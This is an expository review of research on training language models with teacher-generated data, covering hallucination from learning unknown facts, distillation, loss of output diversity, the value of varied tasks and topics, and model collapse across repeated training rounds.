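Imitation can do harm even when the teacher's answers are all correct. A strong teacher can correctly state many facts that a small student can't. Suppose a training example contains a question about where a small town is, and the teacher correctly names the county. Even if the town never appeared in the student's earlier training data, training on this answer pushes the student to name a county with confidence. The student may learn that particular fact, but it may also learn to produce a plausible county whenever it lacks the information. Researchers call such invented answers hallucinations.

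Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, one of Google's base models. To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it in ten different prompts, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then built training sets of equal size from facts the model knew to different degrees, and tested each resulting model on questions outside the training data.

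| Base model's answers to the training questions | Test score, stopped early | Test score, fully trained | Fully trained, on facts the base model knew best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After the full 50 passes of training on unknown facts, the model failed on nearly half of the questions that it had reliably answered before (last column). Stopping after 5 to 10 passes avoided most of this harm, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Facts that the model partly knew made the best training data.

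Gekhman and colleagues also mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions and fitted a simple equation to the test scores:

$$\text{score} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two *N*s count the known and unknown examples the model has learned to answer correctly, and |*D*| is the size of the dataset. Learning an unknown fact harms the model slightly more than learning a known one helps it. The harm also spread to other kinds of question, so training on the locations of obscure towns could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

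One remedy is to train the student to reply "I don't know" to questions it couldn't already answer. When these made up half the training examples and training ran in full, the model answered 56% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. With the original answers, it answered every question and got 39% right. Removing those examples from the training data also helped. Both remedies require testing which questions the student can already answer, which a filter for false answers doesn't do.

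The experiment used one model and short factual questions, so the size of the effect in ordinary instruction tuning is uncertain. Later work is consistent with its result. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training on facts about new individuals quickly damaged what a model knew about the old ones, while the model learned the new facts slowly. Mixing old facts back into the training data only partly solved the problem. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism, in which learning a new answer makes that answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. Raghavendra and colleagues are more optimistic. They taught Llama 3 8B about recent news events, and report that a model already tuned on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did.

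### How the 2023 conclusion has held up

The smaller models trained on R1's outputs are a clear counterexample to the claim that imitation does little for problem solving. The claim about facts has held up better, but whether it holds depends on the training method and on what the examples contain.

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated facts from skill by inventing facts that no model could work out. Each fact was a random table giving an output digit for every pair of input digits. Their students knew 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. One teacher knew five more tables. Another knew no extra tables but could solve separate branches of a problem and combine the results.

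Tang and Yang used on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79% of problems with structures that weren't in their training, compared with under 1% for students of a teacher with no extra skill. Students of the teacher with more tables answered only 13% of questions about those tables. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability for it, so a correct digit to which the student gives very low probability has almost no influence on training.

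Forward KL, which uses the teacher's probabilities as weights, raised the score on the new tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3 4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma 2 2B. The results were about the same when the training text came from the teacher. Ordinary training on written answers is close to using forward KL on the teacher's text, so it can teach facts if the examples contain them. That fits the 2023 results, in which 6,000 factual questions helped and a much larger mixture of general conversation didn't.

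The pattern also appeared with real questions. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after which it answered 85% of them. Its student scored 11% before on-policy distillation and 10% after, although distillation used the same questions. A mathematics teacher that scored 44% on competition problems raised its student's score from 17% to 24%.

Students pick up a teacher's style, including how it goes about a long task. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) recorded the actions of ten coding agents, such as searching, editing and running tests. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model trained on the work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference between the student's and teacher's patterns of actions was 0.25 on a scale where 0 means identical, about half the difference between other pairs of models. Both were unusually likely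 to create a file and then immediately run a test. The similarity had little to do with whether the student succeeded. The student shared 20.4% of its teacher's patterns of tool use when it solved a task and 19.3% when it failed.

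## Why do generated instructions and answers resemble one another?

In January 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023). More than 90% of the 1,008 jokes they received were versions of the same 25. The most common, told 140 times, was about a scarecrow that won an award because he was outstanding in his field. The four most common jokes made up half of the total.

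All 25 jokes were already on the web, so ChatGPT had probably memorised them. A few of the others combined different jokes. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly, which mixes a joke about money with one about a watch. Jentzsch and Kersting considered whether OpenAI had given ChatGPT a fixed list of jokes. They rejected this idea because a program choosing at random from a list would tell each joke about equally often, and ChatGPT told some of the 25 only five times.

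The problem persisted after that version of ChatGPT. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with five separate requests for a joke about coffee. All five answers are the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. That joke was also among the 25.

### Measuring sameness

The simplest measures count shared words, as Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L filter does, or count how many different short phrases a set of texts contains. These measures all miss paraphrases.

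Embeddings are meant to solve this. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, *v*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. For a set of *n* answers, researchers usually report the mean over all pairs:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

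Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a length and style, so they get a high similarity score even if their ideas differ. The mean score also doesn't show how similarity varies within a set. Ten mild variations on a theme can have the same mean as eight near-copies and two unusual answers.

Entropy avoids embeddings but requires someone, or another model, to sort the answers by idea first. If *p_i* is the share of answers that express idea *i*, the entropy is

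$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is 0 if every answer expresses the same idea, and it rises as the answers spread over more ideas. Since a value such as 1.6 is hard to interpret, researchers often report its exponential, the effective number of ideas:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time, two each comparing it to a river, a thief, a weaver, a fire and a train. Each idea has a share of 0.2, so the entropy is 5 × 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.609, and the effective number is 5. Now suppose six metaphors use the river and the other four ideas appear once each. The river contributes 0.6 × 0.511 = 0.307 and the others contribute 4 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.921. The entropy is 1.228 and the effective number is 3.4. The set still contains five ideas, but it is only about as varied as a set of three or four equally common ideas.

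The effective number can mislead too. It is 1.9 when eight metaphors use the river and two other ideas appear once each, and 2.0 when five use the river and five use the thief. These sets are quite different, so it helps to report the share of the most common idea as well. For ChatGPT's 25 jokes, the published counts give an effective number of about 15, and it would have been only 23 even if every remaining joke had been different.

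The result also depends on what counts as a different idea. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. Under this definition, standard measures of word overlap matched people's judgements poorly, so the researchers trained a classifier, which agreed with people roughly three times out of four.

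### Why a model repeats itself

The most basic cause is sampling. A model gives some continuations much higher probabilities than others, so the likely ones come up often. Developers can adjust this with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the first token decides which of three jokes a model tells, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. Commercial services often use a temperature below 1 by default, or cut off the least likely tokens. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that it adds incoherence more reliably than novelty.

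Sampling doesn't explain why the probabilities are so uneven to begin with. One proposed cause is that people prefer familiar text when they rate answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the rating, or reward, of an answer as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the probability that a base model gives it, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters reward an answer for being likely as well as for being good. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is reasonable evidence of a bias, though helpfulness involves more than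 correctness, and some of the likelier answers may simply have been clearer.

*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what happens when a developer trains a model on such ratings and penalises it for moving away from the base model. The best possible model under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

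where β is the strength of the penalty. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose that two jokes are equally good, but the base model is three times as likely to tell the first. If γ is 2, the trained model is nine times as likely to tell it. The bias therefore matters most for requests with many equally good answers, which are also the ones where a developer would want variety.

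The other main likely cause is the tuning data, which covers a much narrower range than the base model's training text. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that models that fitted their tuning data more closely wrote less varied text, and that adding tuning examples reduced variety further. But tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that tuning can bring a model closer to the right level of variety whether it starts with too much or too little.

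### Tracing the loss through Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 published the model at every stage of training, so researchers can see where its outputs become less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt and measured diversity as the mean distance between the outputs' embeddings (1 minus cosine similarity).

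All the versions come from one base model. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models, which answer directly, started from the tuned Think model and were trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, skipped instruction tuning and DPO. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

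| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety during instruction tuning, which left DPO little to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrow data from two teachers. The Instruct line continued from the tuned Think model, and a second round of tuning on broader data raised its diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. This supports their explanation, but the two datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether they contained reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the number of teachers and the kind of text they wrote.

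The Think models also write out their reasoning before answering, which could have made their final answers less varied. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply on difficult tasks, but the answers were hardly more varied. The loss of variety was therefore in the trained weights, so a developer can't undo it by asking the same model to answer directly.

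Most of the lost diversity was in meaning. For story writing, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between embeddings, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A filter that compared only words would have rated these stories as more diverse than the base model's. A judge model rated them above the base model's stories more than 97% of the time, so the training that made the stories more alike also raised their judged quality.

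Variety fell partly because the models made fewer mistakes. A problem usually has many more possible wrong answers than right ones, and the base model solved school-level mathematics problems 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the Think model. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise requirements, but only 38% remained on one set of programming problems. Among correct answers, the Think models were more varied than the Instruct models.

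### Larger models and base models

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested 20 tuned models on 1,100 requests that allow many answers, such as naming a grey filly or recommending a car. They sampled ten answers to each request and counted how many were different.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 2.9 |
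| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The usefulness score counts only answers that are both new and good. The smallest Llama model scored lowest of the four, which means much of its variety was of little value. The smallest Gemma model was both the most varied and the most useful of its family. GPT-4o was slightly more varied than its smaller version, so smaller models are not more varied in every family.

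Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the requests themselves. As a group, they gave more varied answers than most of the models, although they all worked or studied at the same university. GPT-4o's names for the filly included Silver Mist, Silvermist and Luna Mist, while the researchers suggested Oolong, Teazle and Greg.

Springer and colleagues found that larger models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones only after tuning. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes write stories, and a judge model labelled features such as the location and genre. The larger models had higher entropy among base models but lower entropy among tuned ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that a larger model can fit the narrow tuning data more tightly.

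On this account, tuning destroys variety the base model had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue instead that tuning mainly reveals favourites the base model already had. They tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 of LIMA's examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they later tested. The tuned model still had a clear favourite for four of the five topics.

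They then tried to change which metaphors the model used most by adding one example metaphor per topic. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, it appeared in 48% to 92% of new answers. When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%. One added example compared time to a sandwich, but the model didn't learn it and still compared time to a river in 48% of answers. The model started using such an unlikely metaphor only after five to seven copies were added.

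Base models also converged without any tuning when the prompt began with a cheerful opening. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama produced continuations ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of Llama's continuations used a river. With the same opening, 85% of Olmo 3's continuations and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. Base models are trained on text by many kinds of writers, and the cheerful opening may simply indicate which kind to imitate.

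These results can be partly reconciled. Springer and colleagues found plenty of variety when base models continued a story without the voice of an assistant. Fortier and colleagues found much less once that voice was present. The formula for typicality bias is consistent with both findings, since it makes a model's most likely outputs even likelier without changing which outputs those are. But the most likely outputs sometimes differed between the base model and its tuned versions, so the base model can't determine them completely.

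Studies disagree more clearly about the effect of preference optimisation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues found large losses of diversity at both stages in Olmo 3. Fortier and colleagues also tested Olmo 3, and found that its answers were already similar after instruction tuning and that later stages made them only modestly more so.

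Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of scale. In the figures of Karouzos and colleagues, DPO reduces the mean distance between Instruct outputs by more than a third, from roughly 0.20 to 0.12. Expressed as similarity, the same change is a rise from 0.80 to 0.88, which looks small. The tasks and embedding models also differed. The safest conclusion is that either stage can make a model's outputs less varied, and that the data used at each stage affects how much.

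### Do different models have the same ideas?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that using several teachers may not make the data more varied. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had a mean similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

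Across pairs of different models, the mean similarity between answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, a plot of the embeddings appeared to show two clusters, a large one about rivers and a small one about weavers.

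Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that answers to unrelated requests were too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request will be more alike than an answer about religion and an answer about oxygen. They therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

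The median similarity between answers in different groups was 0.70 when a language model grouped them by idea and 0.72 when a clustering program grouped them by embedding. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence. A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show by itself that two answers share an idea. This also weakens the first experiment by Fortier and colleagues, who used the same requests and embedding model and took similarities above 0.7 as a sign of convergence. Their counts of metaphors don't have this problem.

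A difference remains after the correction. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Some of the excess is presumably real repetition, but how it compares with repetition in human writing is unknown because neither group had a comparable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

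Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 models, most of them newer, and had a language model record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original researchers' data, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore describe the answers as one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

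The effective number of ideas was 6.2 when answers that listed several metaphors were included. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.9, and 85% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. People have used the river comparison since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might favour it too.

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious, describing the clusters as two regions that stand out in the plot and the comparison with unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline". The disagreement is now mostly about how much of the similarity is a problem. The similarity seems to persist, since the 15 newer models had a mean similarity of 0.805, about the same as the older ones.

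### What follows for a dataset from one teacher

These experiments apply most directly to instructions that a teacher writes from a fixed prompt. A developer who sends "Write a maths problem" 10,000 times samples from one uneven distribution, as Jentzsch and Kersting did with jokes. Larger samples mostly add copies of the most common problems. In a sample of 100, an idea with an 80% chance of appearing in each output will appear about 80 times, while one with a 1% chance will be missing more than a third of the time.

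Most datasets have only one answer per instruction, so the model's most common choices recur in answers to different instructions. If a dataset contains 50 differently worded instructions to write a metaphor about time, perhaps 40 of the answers will mention a river, even though each is a good answer to its own instruction. Neither removing duplicate instructions nor scoring examples one at a time will prevent this.

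Changing the prompt can help, which is the purpose of the seeds and personas described earlier. Asking for several outputs at once can also help. A model that always gives its most likely answer will repeat the same joke each time it is asked for one, but will give five different jokes when asked for a list of five. Verbalized Sampling also asks the model to state a probability for each item, and in creative writing this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one item at a time. The probabilities may not be necessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked to list up to 100 of them, and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

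Asking for originality is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried such prompts, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding-based measure of diversity more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance. A developer who checked only the embedding-based measure would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

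Adding a second teacher should help most where the two tend to give different answers. The lowest similarities between models in *Artificial Hivemind*, around 0.71, are about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, so some pairs of teachers may overlap less than the title suggests. For a metaphor about time, though, models from three companies mostly used a river, and a second teacher would probably add more river metaphors. A developer can check whether a second teacher adds new ideas by sorting a few hundred outputs by idea before paying for the rest.

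## Does more varied data make a better student?

Training data can vary in its tasks, its topics, the wording of its instructions and its answers. "Give three tips for staying healthy" and "Give three tips for staying safe online" have the same task but different topics, while "How can I stay healthy?" differs from the first mainly in wording. A student may benefit from one kind of variety and not from another, so a dataset with a high overall diversity score won't necessarily produce a better student.

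### Tasks

The clearest evidence is about varying the tasks. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, used a fully controllable artificial task. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model had to apply it to the first match in a longer string. For example, the rule "an → ot" changes "banana" to "botana".

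One study trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples each, varying the number of different rules, and tested them on rules that weren't in the training data. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, although they had over 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules.

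In another experiment, a large number of similar rules wasn't enough. The rules used only highly regular strings, with repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated patterns (abcabc) or mirrored patterns. Models trained on one of these types could apply new rules of the same type, but scored zero on less regular strings. Combining the first two types didn't help, but combining all three did. Thousands of instructions of one type may leave a student unprepared for other types.

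When a few rules supplied most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules did much worse, but those trained on 10,000 or more were hardly affected. Teacher models also write some kinds of tasks more often than others, but a developer may not need to balance a dataset perfectly if it includes enough different tasks. However, the threshold of 400 rules comes from tiny models and one artificial task, and there's no reason to expect the same number for real instructions.

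Experiments with real tasks suggest the same. Havrilla and colleagues describe one that used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks. Adding tasks improved performance on new ones, but going beyond 64 examples per task made little difference. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the variety of tasks improved tool-using models' performance on unfamiliar tasks and tools more than increasing the amount of data did, even when the more varied dataset was a quarter of the size.

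In *Only-IF* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton also tested real instructions. They tuned Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems, replacing some of the problems with general instructions from OpenOrca. The table shows average test scores.

| Training data | All tests | Instruction following | All other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
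| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 OpenOrca | 45.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The mixed set of 20,000 examples beat 80,000 examples of the narrower kind, but only because of its large advantage in following instructions. On the other tests, the larger dataset did better whether or not it was mixed.

Too much unrelated data can also hurt a specialized model. A coding model tuned on 20,000 coding examples averaged 64.2 on four programming tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general ones from Alpaca raised the average to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 reached with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 instead gave 64.5. These differences are small, and one of the tests, HumanEval, has only 164 problems.

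### Wording

Varied wording seems to help when the student is given instructions in an unfamiliar format. Honovich and colleagues added paraphrased instructions to their generated data, and the student's scores rose by 3.3 to 12.1 points on three sets of tasks. On a fourth, Super-NaturalInstructions, its score fell. The teacher's example tasks had come from that collection, so the data without paraphrases already matched its format. The paraphrases also helped when the dataset stayed the same size, so the improvement didn't come only from having more examples.

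For a single task, a student may not need paraphrased instructions. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using the same wording in every example, then measured how much their scores varied across rephrasings of the instruction. Training reduced this variation by 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was already much less sensitive to wording, and training made no clear difference.

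### Topics and other attributes

A developer can vary topics by naming them in the prompt, much as the persona method varies the imagined writer. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, tested this on data for text classifiers. Their plain prompt asked ChatGPT for a New York Times news item in a given category, such as the federal budget. A second prompt added a subtopic, a length, a writing style and a continent, and a program picked each one at random from a list. The researchers had chosen the best options for these lists from ChatGPT's suggestions.

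They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on equal amounts of each kind of data and of real texts. The table gives its accuracy on real texts, in percent.

| Texts to classify | Plain prompts | Prompts with attributes | Real training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 75.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 57.3 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| Reddit posts | 53.5 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| Stack Exchange posts | 42.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 |

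With attributes in their prompts, Yu and colleagues matched the results of plain prompts with only 5% of the spending on ChatGPT. Raising the temperature with plain prompts didn't significantly help. When they used the best-performing value of each attribute in every prompt, the student did worse than with random combinations, which suggests that it benefited from the variation itself and not from a particularly good length or style.

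But added variety can make labels less reliable. ChatGPT suggested "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" as a subtopic for the economy category, but the subtopic fits international business equally well. Yu and colleagues therefore removed subtopics that belonged to more than one category. Without such a filter, accuracy on Amazon reviews was 61.7% instead of 66.1%.

The plain prompts also produced a strong regional bias. According to a classifier, 68% of the generated news was about North America and 0.7% about Africa. Real New York Times articles also lean heavily towards North America, so ChatGPT may partly have been imitating the newspaper. But the biases didn't always match. Real tennis articles were more often about North America than Oceania, while the generated ones were more often about Oceania. Picking the continent at random made the coverage roughly even, which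 also differs from the newspaper's real coverage.

### Picking from a list

Attribute prompts require someone to prepare the options. *GenQA* (Chen, Qadri and colleagues, 2024) had the model write them as part of each output. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave only 33 different colours when asked for a random colour 1,000 times. It gave 383 when asked to list 100 colours and print the one at a position that a program picked at random each time. Adding a second list, of 100 variants of the chosen colour, raised the total to 782.

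To generate instructions, the model lists 60 topics, states the one at a random position, lists 60 subtopics of it and states one of those. It then writes a question that requires expertise in the subtopic but isn't about it. Without this condition, Gemini tended to write questions about the field itself, such as who founded cultural anthropology.

Chen and colleagues worried that the model might arrange its list to suit the number in the prompt, so they also tried having the model pick an item at random. To their surprise, this didn't make the questions more random. The most varied academic questions came from prompts in which the program supplied the number, so a random number generator is the better option for developers who want a random choice.

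GenQA eventually contained over 11 million questions. A Llama 3 8B student trained on part of it won 7.8% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 7.1% for one trained on the same amount of *WizardLM* data. On nine standard tests, the two students averaged 67.7 and 67.8, respectively. Since neither student trained on questions from the repetitive plain prompt, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra variety helped.

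### Answers

Much less is known about variety in the answers. Changing an instruction usually changes its answer too, so most of these experiments can't separate the effects of the two. In the string-rewriting task, each rule and input allowed only one correct answer. The experiments on Olmo 3 suggest that a student trained on a narrow range of answers will write less varied text. Less varied text matters for stories or brainstorming, but it doesn't show that the student will be less accurate on questions with one right answer.

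### Quality and diversity

Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that quality mainly improves performance on tasks similar to the training data, while diversity mainly improves performance on unfamiliar ones. Efforts to raise quality can reduce diversity. Suppose that 9,000 examples cover common topics and 1,000 cover rare ones, and that the teacher writes worse answers on rare topics. If 60% of the common examples and 20% of the rare ones pass a strict filter, 5,400 and 200 remain. Rare topics then make up 3.6% of the data instead of 10%, even if every filtering decision is correct. AlpaGasus's filter removed most of its programming examples in a similar way. Sampling at a low temperature also reduces diversity, because the teacher's most likely answers are often sound but similar.

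A developer can include both goals in the selection method. Bukharin and Zhao (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, chose a subset *S* with a high value of

$$\alpha\, q(S) + (1-\alpha)\, d(S)$$

where *q* is the quality of the chosen examples, *d* is their diversity, and α sets the balance. To calculate *d*, they took each example in the full dataset and measured its similarity to the closest chosen one. A subset therefore scores badly on diversity if it leaves part of the dataset without a similar example.

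In two of five settings, the student's worst results were poorer with data selected for quality alone than with data selected at random. In one comparison, adding diversity improved the average result by 4.2% over quality alone, and the worst results by 6.3%. Averages can therefore understate the harm from a narrow dataset, which falls mainly on the instructions that the student handles worst. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also found that its selection method worked best with a diversity check, but beat training on the full dataset even without one.

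### Training on a predecessor's output

The loss of variety can build up if each model trains on text from the one before. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance as successive models train on more and more generated data. This cycle takes more than one round of teaching. It can start when students become teachers or when their text ends up in later training data.

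In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 changed the probabilities of three jokes from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. If the next model learns those proportions exactly and samples at the same temperature, the jokes appear 94%, 6% and less than 0.1% of the time. Rare items can also vanish without a low temperature, because a finite sample may miss them by chance, leaving the next model no examples to learn from. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that relying on only a few sources of generated text makes the resulting model more fragile.

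Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, use a linear model to show why this raises errors. If the features of the data vary independently, the expected error from imperfect learning is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{v_i^{\text{real}}}{v_i^{\text{train}}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of features, σ² the noise in the answers, and each *v* the variance of one feature in the real or the training data. With two features that vary as much in training as in reality, the sum is 2. If the variance of one feature falls to a tenth in the training data, the sum is 11, so the error is 5.5 times as large. The model can't learn the effect of something that hardly changes in its examples. Language models are far more complicated, but the same problem could arise when a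 dataset includes too few examples of some kind of task.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that early work on collapse usually assumed each new dataset would replace the old one. They found that the error stays within a limit if developers keep the original human data and add generated data to it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 human-written examples concern a rare topic, and that each of five rounds adds 10,000 generated examples, none of them on that topic. The topic's share falls from 1% to 0.17%, but all 100 examples remain in the data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a proof that preserving any fixed share of real data in each round prevents unlimited drift.

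A limit on the error stops it from growing indefinitely but doesn't guarantee that it will keep falling as developers add data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop further progress. The two results are therefore compatible, but it is less clear how closely either mathematical setting resembles ordinary instruction tuning, particularly when a stronger model or a program checks the new examples.

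### Strong skills and weak skills

Luo and colleagues tested repeated rounds of instruction tuning that kept the human data. In each round, the current model wrote new instructions, GPT-5 mini checked or corrected the answers, and the researchers trained a new model from the same starting point on all the data so far. The table shows average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and reasoning after five rounds. KITE is their method for generating and choosing instructions.

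| Model | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct added | KITE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Adding Self-Instruct data gave every model a lower average than training on the human data alone, even though GPT-5 mini had checked the answers. No model's average fell below its level before training.

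The averages also hid changes in particular skills. On school-level mathematics problems, training on accumulated generated data made Llama 3 8B better at problems about data and money, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. Luo and colleagues call this a polarization of competence. They say this happens because a model left to write its own instructions mostly produces ones that use skills it already has.

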